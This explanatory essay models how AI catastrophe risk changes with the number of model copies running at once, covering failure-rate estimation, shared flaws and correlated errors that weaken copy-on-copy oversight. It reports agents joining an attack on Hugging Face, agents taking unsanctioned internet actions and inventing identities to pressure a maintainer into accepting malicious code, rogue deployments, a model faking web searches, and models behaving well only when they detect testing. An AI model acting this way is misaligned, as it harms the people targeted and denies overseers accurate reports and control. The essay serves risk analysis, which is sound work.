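# How the risk of an AI catastrophe changes with the number of instances running at once

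## What is counted, and the shapes the risk can take

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Training sets the weights and is very expensive. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights can run one copy of the model or, with enough hardware, millions at once. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this easy duplication a fundamental fact about software-based AI, since it lets developers spread the cost of training over millions of running copies. According to the essay *Counting AGIs*, a hundred million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, while a small number of expensive ones would leave the world virtually unchanged.

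Harm need not follow the same rule. A model with a dangerous defect might do a million times as much damage in a million copies as in one. It might do all its damage with the first copy. Or it might be harmless until enough copies are running to cause damage together. To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, or to lower it by running fewer copies, we have to know which case applies, and that depends on the kind of harm.

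The risk here comes from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and would reject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misalignment from misuse, in which people use AI to do deliberate harm, and from systemic risks, which can arise from the way AI fits into economies and institutions even if no single system behaves badly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes consistent failures, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal, from incoherent ones, in which its errors vary from one attempt to the next. This distinction matters for counting because copies of a consistently wrong model would probably err in the same direction, while incoherent errors would probably scatter.

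A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control, and lesser harms are incidents. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three narrower outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. They point out that proving severe disruption falls far short of proving any of these. The same caution applies to the broader definition, because researchers have only incidents to study and every step from an incident to a catastrophe needs its own argument.

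### One set of weights, many instances

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context and task. The context is everything the copy has to work from: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the text it has already produced. An agent is an instance that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer.

Many instances of a model can share one copy of its weights. To save money, operators load the weights once into the memory of a chip, or a group of chips, and process a batch of contexts together. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes the two stages of this processing. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the input tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel and store the intermediate results in a KV cache. In the second, called decoding,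 they produce the output one token at a time. Each instance has its own cache, which the chips use to produce each new token and then update with an entry for it.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware appendix to a scenario of very fast AI progress, gives a worked example. It assumes an inference chip of 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes. After a reserve of 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, 11 remain for caches, enough for 440 contexts of 20,000 tokens each. One loaded set of weights thus runs 440 instances. (The forecast uses the word "instance" for the loaded weights, and "copies" for the 440.)

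An instance resembles a human worker in that it has a task to do, but instances are quicker to add and more alike. A firm with enough chips and memory can add a thousand instances at once, whereas to add a thousand engineers it has to find a thousand people, who differ in training, habits and scruples. The new instances all have the same dispositions because the same weights produce them, but their contexts differ. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that separate instances can behave differently because users instruct them differently, an attacker hijacks one of them, or one malfunctions.

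Chan and colleagues tie an instance to a context window and an initial user, which is roughly one chat session. They treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or act on something they share, such as the same user's bank account. But causally independent instances can still make the same mistake on the same day, because the disposition behind it is in the weights of both.

### Why the count is uncertain

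The definition is clear in simple cases. When a user asks a chatbot to regenerate a response, Chan and colleagues count the new branch as a new instance, because the two branches can diverge. When software merges two sessions into one, the merged session is a third instance, because the original two may continue. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) gives every sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work) its own identity, even if it runs for only seconds.

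When applied to real use, these rules give counts that vary widely. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an imagined household in 2030 whose owner agrees to let an AI agent improve the internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which in turn work with models from other companies. The agent and its copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen. The article also cites the developer of Kimi K2.5, which already advertises that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. A single request can therefore involve between one and 101 instances, and the operator may not know how many until the work is under way.

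For the purposes of legal liability, Arbel and colleagues want to group AI entities that pursue the same goals, however many copies that involves, because a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals. A risk estimate needs the number of running copies first and then, separately, the number that are acting together. Starting with groups that share goals would mean assuming the second number in advance.

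The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face shows how much the possible counts of instances can differ. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its experiments, of which about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. The number launched is the relevant one for the chance that any agent misbehaves, while one of the two smaller numbers is relevant to what the agents could do together. The agents started in several batches, so the number launched also differs from the number running at any one moment.

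Idle agents also complicate the count. In the tests of *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), an installed agent went through 32 separate conversations. Each one started without the earlier dialogue and reloaded the agent's identity and memory from stored files. Between conversations the agent existed only as those files. A company may thus have a million customers with "an agent" each but only a few thousand instances running at a given moment. Idle agents add nothing to the number running, but they can still affect risk, because an agent whose memory file has been corrupted will load that file when it next starts.

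Some instances may also be missing from the operator's records, and these are the hardest to include in the count. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that agents inside the leading AI companies in those months could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones, and that the plausible robustness of such deployments would rise substantially within months.

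### Instances, tokens and instance-days

Ten instances that each produce 45 tokens a second have the same total output as one instance that produces 450. Whether the two arrangements are equally dangerous depends on what the instances might do. The ten slow instances can attempt ten things or watch ten places at once, while the fast one can finish a long chain of reasoning before anyone has read its first page.

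Operators can choose between the two. AI 2027 calculates that a thousand of its hypothetical chips could run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 instances at 1,350. Each fast instance works thirty times as quickly, but the slow arrangement produces almost fifteen times as many tokens in total, because large batches use the hardware better. So neither the number of chips nor the number of instances is enough to tell how much work the model is doing.

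Tokens per second come closer to measuring work, and operators can meter them, but a token is not a fixed amount of work either. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 generated around 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and tries to convert this into a number of human workers. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens a day, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take people an hour gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI combines the first two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That interval spans nearly three orders of magnitude for one company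 and one model, and most of the disagreement between the methods is about what counts as one worker.

Instances are still the better unit for questions about simultaneous action, as long as one also states how fast they run. The number running at the same time is the concurrency, N. Instance-days, the number of instances multiplied by the days they run, measure the total opportunity for failure.

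The number of instances running at once can change while the total running time stays the same. A thousand instances running for one day and one instance running for a thousand days both make 1,000 instance-days. If each instance-day carries the same small chance of a mishap, the expected number of mishaps is the same in both cases. But only the thousand can act at the same moment, split a job between them, or overwhelm the people who are supposed to check their work. Overseers of the single instance also have nearly three years to notice a first mishap and change something before the next, whereas the thousand may all finish on the same day.

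### Risk as a function of N

Here, risk(N) means the probability that a given model causes a given harm over a stated period, say a year, when N instances run throughout. To isolate the effect of N, everything else stays fixed, including the model's abilities, its permissions, the tasks people set it and the quality of the monitoring. In practice these change along with N, since a developer that restricts access usually also changes who the users are. The function can take four basic shapes.

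In the proportional shape, doubling the number of instances doubles the risk. This shape describes harms that each instance has a small chance of causing separately, such as deleting a customer's database. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) assumes this shape when it warns that even a very small failure rate leads to many failures over millions of uses. The paper adds that a system that replicates itself may amplify a failure. In that case, the risk would grow faster than the number of instances.

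The curve levels off when the first occurrence does most of the harm. For example, once one instance has stolen the model's weights by copying them to an outside server, a second theft adds little harm. The risk then depends on the chance that at least one instance succeeds. That chance grows almost in proportion to the number of instances while it is small, then flattens as it nears certainty. The curve can also level off because additional instances repeat work others have already done.

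A flat curve means that the number of instances hardly matters once at least one is running. It describes harm from a flaw that every copy shares and that ordinary use is bound to bring out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives a hypothetical case that fits, although the paper uses it for another purpose. A model is told to write a secure chat program and not to attack software. It has worked out that a widely used cryptographic library contains an unknown vulnerability, so it avoids the affected function with an odd workaround, which reveals where the vulnerability is. One instance whose code is public is enough to expose the vulnerability, and a million more writing the same workaround would reveal nothing new. The uncertainty is almost entirely about whether the model has the flaw, and running fewer copies does not make that less likely.

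The risk has a threshold shape when an outcome needs many instances at once. It stays near zero until N reaches some critical number and then rises steeply. Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous capabilities that no individual agent has. There is some evidence for this mechanism, though only at the scale of an incident. METR found that the agents on the message board reached milestones they could not have reached alone. It is much harder to say whether any catastrophe has such a threshold, and at what number.

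One model can carry all four kinds of risk at the same time. Each harm has its own curve, and one or another dominates the total, so the benefit of running fewer instances depends on the shape of the dominant curve. Suppose a developer planned to run 1,000,000 instances of a new model and settles for 100,000. If the main danger is proportional to the number of instances, the developer has removed nine-tenths of it. If the curve is flat, the developer has removed nothing. If it levels off, the reduction lies somewhere in between, and could be tiny if 100,000 instances were already enough to make the harm nearly certain. If there is a threshold at 500,000 instances, the restriction removes almost all of the risk. If the threshold is 5 million, there was no such risk to remove, and if it is 50,000, the developer is still running enough instances to exceed it.

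A quantitative risk model that multiplies danger by the number of instances therefore assumes the first of these answers, even if its builders didn't intend it to. One that multiplies by instance-days also leaves out timing. The same developer could get the same tenfold cut in instance-days by running all 1,000,000 instances for one month in ten, but during that month they would be as able to act together as before.

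## Separate failures: when risk grows in proportion to use

In the simplest case, each of N instances has the same small chance, p, of failing in a way that causes a given harm in a day, and a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. A single instance gets through the day without failing with probability 1 − p, so all N do with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected number of failures, which is the average over many such days, is Np.

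The following table illustrates this with p set at one in a million.

| Instances running for one day | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% |

Up to 100,000 instances, the expected number of failures per day and the probability of at least one are nearly the same, because two failures rarely happen on the same day. Beyond that, the expected number keeps growing in proportion to N, while the probability levels off just below 100%. With a million instances, 37% of days have no failures, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more, which brings the average up to one.

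If each of N queries has a probability p of producing a harmful output, the average number of harmful outputs is Np. The probability of at least one is also close to Np, but only while Np is well below one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It correctly gives an average of one harmful output a day, but a footnote also uses Np to approximate the probability of at least one, which gives 1 when the correct value is 63%.

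The expected number of failures is the right measure for harms that add up, such as deleted databases. The probability of at least one failure is a better measure when the first failure does nearly all the damage.

### Why only instance-days count

Over a longer period, the exponent in the formula is the total number of instance-days. For a given total, the chance of at least one failure and the expected number of failures are therefore the same however many instances run at once.

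A cap on how many instances run at once reduces this kind of risk only if it reduces the total work, as it would if the delay made customers give up on some of it. Suppose an operator has ten million instance-days of work waiting and may run only 100,000 instances at a time. If all of it still gets done, it takes a hundred days instead of one, but the expected number of failures is still ten and the chance of at least one is still 99.995%.

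The slower schedule gives the operator time to correct the cause after a first failure. But that failure is still just as likely, so the extra time helps only with harms that people can recover from.

### When one failure is enough

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the chance of at least one failure because, for high-stakes risks, a single failure can be catastrophic. Its running example is a model that gives a user instructions for making chlorine gas. That answer is a failure, but it does harm only if the user makes and releases the gas, and even then the harm would fall far short of a catastrophe as defined here.

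Most failures of a single instance would become catastrophic only if something else also went wrong. One failure is enough only if the harm can continue without further failures and nobody can stop or reverse it. An instance that copied its weights to a server beyond the developer's reach might come close to meeting these conditions, although whoever or whatever controlled the copy would still have to do something catastrophic with it.

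This extra step changes the shape of the curve. Suppose that p is again one in a million and that one failure in a million leads to a catastrophe. A million instances running for a year make 365 million instance-days and about 365 failures. An incident is then almost certain, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.04%, and doubling the number of instances doubles it. So the chance of an incident can level off near 100% while the chance of a catastrophe still grows in proportion to use. Nobody has measured how often a failure leads to a catastrophe, and a guess ten times higher would make the chance of a catastrophe about ten times higher.

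### Estimating a rate too small to see

Even p is difficult to measure. If a developer tests a model 2,000 times and sees no failure, the failure rate could still be 0.15%, since a model with that rate would pass all 2,000 tests about one time in twenty. If each test represents one instance-day, that rate would mean 1,500 failures a day among a million instances. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

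In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model to write more secure code. Two thousand samples from either the original or the retrained model typically contained no failures, so the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand samples to show that it had.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to forecast failures from tests in which none has yet occurred. They estimate how likely each query is to bring out the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks harmless in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is one in 10,000. Their method works as follows:

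1. Take 100 to 1,000 queries of the kind expected in deployment and estimate the elicitation probability of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log(probability)), which rises as the probability rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts such a line for distributions whose upper tail approaches a shape called the Gumbel distribution.
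4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, which they convert back into a probability.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 100,000. Extending the line gives a predicted probability of about 7 in 100,000 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about one in 800 for the worst of a million. A larger deployment therefore has more queries than the test, and some of them are more dangerous than any in the test.

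Jones and colleagues calculate the total risk as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all queries together. This is the independence formula with a different p for each query. They take the probabilities for ordinary queries from the test results and those for extreme queries from the fitted line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

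The main tests used requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted one curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. But the average error of their method was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some of the misses must have been very large.

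The forecasts of total risk went up to 500,000 queries. Those made from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 on the same scale, a factor of about 20. They are accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to determine whether halving the number of instances would make a deployment safe.

Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned behaviour by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes for an application) and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. They note that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended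 task. They did not forecast the total risk for these behaviours, which is the quantity that depends most directly on N.

The method also assumes that queries in deployment will be of the same kinds as those in the test. Its longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

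### Later methods

Much of the work in 2026 has gone into measuring small probabilities with less computation. Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful sentence in place of all harmful answers in most of their experiments, because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes too much of it. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

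Their results also show how much p depends on the input. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request could matter even more. When another model, Phi-4, was asked a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but it rose to 1.5 in a thousand for the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases.

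To estimate how often a model fails, Reichherzer and colleagues compare its word-by-word probabilities before and after safety training, shift them in the opposite direction to the training until failures become common, and extrapolate back to the real model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. About 1,000 labelled samples were enough to estimate rates down to one in 100,000, which is still ten times the p in the table above.

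These two methods mainly measure rare outputs for a given input. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) distinguishes that problem from how risk builds up over repeated queries or varies across inputs. For example, a model might misbehave half the time in one situation out of 100,000 and never in any other. A million uses would produce about five failures, but a test of 1,000 situations would miss the dangerous one 99% of the time, however often it repeated each of them. The ten highest scores would not reveal the danger either, because they would all come from harmless situations. A misaligned model that waited for a good opportunity would look like this in testing.

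### Rates from real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to real conditions. The OpenAI researchers took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded real traffic the same way. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

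Using real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. A separate instance of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. This matters for any estimate of p because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it can tell it is being watched.

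The resulting rates measure failures per reply. GPT-5.4 produced sexual content that OpenAI disallows in 110 of every 100,000 replies, and disallowed content about self-harm in 3.7. In "calculator hacking", the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

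Some failure rates differ so much between models that replacing one model with another can change the expected number of failures by much more than a moderate limit on use would. Disallowed extremist content was about 18 times as frequent with GPT-5.1 as with GPT-5, though still only 2 replies in 100,000. If OpenAI had halved its traffic when it released GPT-5.1, it would still have had about nine times as many such replies as before.

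This method can miss rare failures too. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of about 700,000 replies would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of them, or one in 35,000. In a deployment with a billion replies a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur almost 29,000 times a day. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the independence formula, the chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5%.

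### Rates from tests, and counts without a rate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported far more serious behaviour, at a far higher rate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, in late July 2026, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. The 10 runs were nine of the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs.

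These percentages don't measure how often agents overstep in deployment. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a configuration that is not available to the public. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear solvable only by going outside the intended task, but agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

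The runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The independence formula does not apply when one failure helps cause another.

The runs offer some evidence on how often a failure leads to harm. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. But it adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Nineteen related attempts without harm provide almost no evidence about whether the chance of harm is one in a hundred or one in a million.

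Many other reports of misbehaviour don't include a denominator. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 instances of cheating and kept those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. No one can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from these cases, because METR selected them and does not know how many runs the companies made.

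Comparisons between models in the list have the same weakness. Anthropic's published reports supplied 21 of the 44 cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, which may only mean that Anthropic published more. The list is better evidence of how seriously agents have misbehaved. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and used deception, but it did not effectively disable monitoring or erase its logs in any of them. METR cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

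The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically. Logs would make the count more complete, but companies would also have to publish how many instance-days or tasks the logs cover before anyone could calculate a rate.

### Whether tiny failure rates dominate at scale

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that "tail risks dominate at scale." On one reading this is true, because any fixed failure rate above zero produces failures if use grows enough. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in ten million means a hundred failures a day. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to bring out the harmful answer. The number of failures therefore falls only if the failure rate drops faster than use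 grows.

More use multiplies common and rare failures equally, so the share of expected harm that comes from rare failures stays the same. Suppose that a mild failure happens once in a thousand uses and a severe one once in ten million. On average, a million uses lead to 1,000 mild failures and 0.1 severe ones, and a billion uses lead to a million mild failures and 100 severe ones. The ratio is 10,000 to one in both cases. If a severe failure does more than 10,000 times as much damage as a mild one, severe failures already account for most of the expected harm at a million uses. People probably haven't seen a severe failure at that point, so their estimate of harm based on experience is too low.

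Besides self-replication, the paper points to competition, which may over time favour behaviours that help a system persist at the expense of alignment. Either could make rare failures a larger share of the harm as use grows. But the proportional curve assumes separate failures and a constant p, whereas replication lets one failure cause others and competition raises p over time.

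## Why copies fail together: shared weights and spread between instances

Instances of one model run on the same weights, so a defect in the weights is in all of them, and a failure in one suggests that others may fail too. Instances that read each other's messages can also pass a failure on. Both mechanisms make failures cluster, whereas the independence formula assumes that each instance fails independently. N affects the risk differently under each mechanism.

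### A flaw in every copy

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one underlying cause makes several components fail, as when a flood stops every backup pump in a power station. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components at once. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in 1,000 and β is 10%. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail one time in a million. With the shared cause, both fail about one time in 10,000, and adding more pumps hardly helps, because the shared cause disables those too.

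Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar point about layers of AI safety techniques. Ten layers that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. With a β of 10%, all ten would fail together about one time in a hundred.

A mixture model can describe how copies of an AI model fail together. With probability q, the model has a flaw that every copy shares, and each instance then fails independently with probability p. Otherwise, in the simplest version, no instance fails. The chance of at least one failure among N instances is q[1 − (1 − p)^N], which never exceeds q.

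Two hypothetical models each run 1,000 instances for a day. Instances of the first fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The second has a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes each instance fail with a probability of 1 in 100. A single instance is equally likely to fail in both cases, and the expected number of failures is 0.1 in both, but the chance of at least one failure is very different.

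| Instances | At least one failure, separate | At least one failure, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1.0% |

When the shared flaw causes failures, it causes many, even though it looks safer in this table. Among 1,000 instances, the chance of five or more failures on the same day is about 8 in 100 million if failures are separate and nearly 1% if the flaw is shared. With 100,000 instances, separate failures would average ten a day and reach five on most days. They would almost never reach 500, but the shared flaw would still cause that many on about 1% of days. However many instances run, separate failures almost never hit a much larger share of them than average.

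In the shared-flaw case, the correlation between the failures of any two instances is only about 0.01, where 1 means that they always fail together. This correlation makes five failures in a day more than 100,000 times as likely, but a researcher who compared pairs of instances could easily miss it.

A misaligned model fits this description if training gave it the wrong aims, because every copy then has those aims. Running fewer copies doesn't change q. In the example, cutting the number of instances from 1,000 to 500 lowers the chance of at least one failure only from 1.00% to 0.99%, and the developer would have to cut to 69 instances to halve it. If the flaw is present, the number of copies does affect how many failures occur and what the copies could achieve together.

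A developer can only change q itself by training the model differently or finding the flaw before release. A shared flaw that shows up in tests is easier to find than a rare separate failure. If a failure occurs in 1 in 100 tests, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. This advantage disappears if the model behaves well whenever it can tell it is being tested.

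Replacing one model with several has a more mixed effect. Suppose ten developers each release a model with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated. The chance that at least one model is flawed rises from 1% to almost 10%, while the chance that all ten are flawed becomes negligible. Variety therefore reduces the risk of outcomes that require most of the world's instances to go wrong, but increases the risk of those that one bad model could cause. Both conclusions depend on the flaws being unrelated, which is doubtful for models trained in similar ways on similar data.

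### How often copies of one model fail together

Nobody can measure q for misaligned aims, but researchers have measured how often copies make the same ordinary mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of agents 18,000 small tasks, in which the first agent handed its work to the second. A program that used no AI model checked whether each agent had broken any of the task's hard rules.

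In 6,000 of the tasks, both agents ran the same small model, mistral-small-24b. One agent failed 39% of the tasks and the other failed 37%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed about 15% of the tasks, but both failed 36%. Both agents failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. An operator who relied on the second copy to catch the first one's failures would have caught very few.

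The handover might explain some of this, since bad work from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. But in another arrangement, two copies worked without seeing each other's output, and both still failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks where at least one did.

Difficult tasks also make agents fail together, even if they aren't copies. To separate the two effects, Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one of the copies with a different model. With two copies, the odds of the second agent failing were nearly 800 times as high when the first had failed as when it had succeeded. With another model from the same company, the figure was about 130, and with one from a different company, a little over 100. Shared weights therefore added a lot to the association, but much of it remained without them. The difference between the two replacements was too small to show that changing the company helps.

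A better model can make the problem worse in relative terms. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. They gave each player one of two hidden conventions for reading hints. Language models then read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player followed. The table gives the results for players whose convention the models had some evidence about.

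| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong, if independent | All three copies wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0.15% | 9% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5.4-mini, but its three copies were all wrong together more than half as often. Beaumaster and Schrater convert this joint error rate into an effective number of observers, meaning the number of independent observers of the same accuracy who would all be wrong equally often. That number is 1.64 for three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and 1.11 for three copies of Opus 5.5.

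Their explanation is a version of the mixture model. Suppose a model is always wrong on 10% of cases and guesses at random between two answers on another 20%. A single copy is wrong 20% of the time, and three copies are all wrong 12.5% of the time. If better training replaces every guess with the right answer, both rates fall to 10%. Training has then halved the error rate of a single copy but lowered the joint error rate by only a fifth, because it did not fix the cases that every copy gets wrong.

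Some of the joint errors in the game came from players who were hard for any model to read. After Beaumaster and Schrater adjusted for this difficulty and for each model's accuracy, GPT-5.4-mini made no more joint errors than predicted, but Opus 5.5 still made 1.66 times as many as predicted.

Shared errors make harm more likely when it takes several errors to cause it, but less likely when one is enough. Beaumaster and Schrater consider two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. If harm requires both to be wrong, it occurs 4% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% when they always coincide. If one wrong belief is enough, the figures are 36% and 20%. Shared errors are therefore especially dangerous where operators use copies of a model to check one another, because harm then occurs only if the checkers fail too.

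All these measurements cover mistakes of judgement on tasks with a correct answer. They do not show how often a model acquires unwanted aims, or how reliably all its copies would act on those aims.

### Errors shared between different models

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, though they might still be better checks on one another than copies are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the pairs agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

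Models agreed more often on their mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. The comparison with random picking probably makes the agreement look more surprising than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. But even if that explains the agreement, a second model that picks the same wrong answer won't catch the first one's mistake.

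Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another source of agreement, the models' accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so even unrelated models agree often if they are accurate. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divides by the largest possible difference. It is 0 for models that agree no more than their accuracy implies and 1 for models that agree completely. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

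Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Across the judges they tested, the preference remained after they controlled for accuracy.

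A later paper, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), supports the general finding. It concludes from similar evidence that counting the companies or model families in a system may overstate how diverse the system is.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Theoretical models often describe the whole dependence with a single number, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) does to keep its calculations manageable. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested this kind of simplification on 67 language models and 330 problems. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the problems, twice the 2.6% predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairs. Another statistical model fitted to the pairs was accurate for two language models at a time but too low by a factor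 of about 2.5 for all 67. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Even so, the result is a reason not to extrapolate from two copies to a million.

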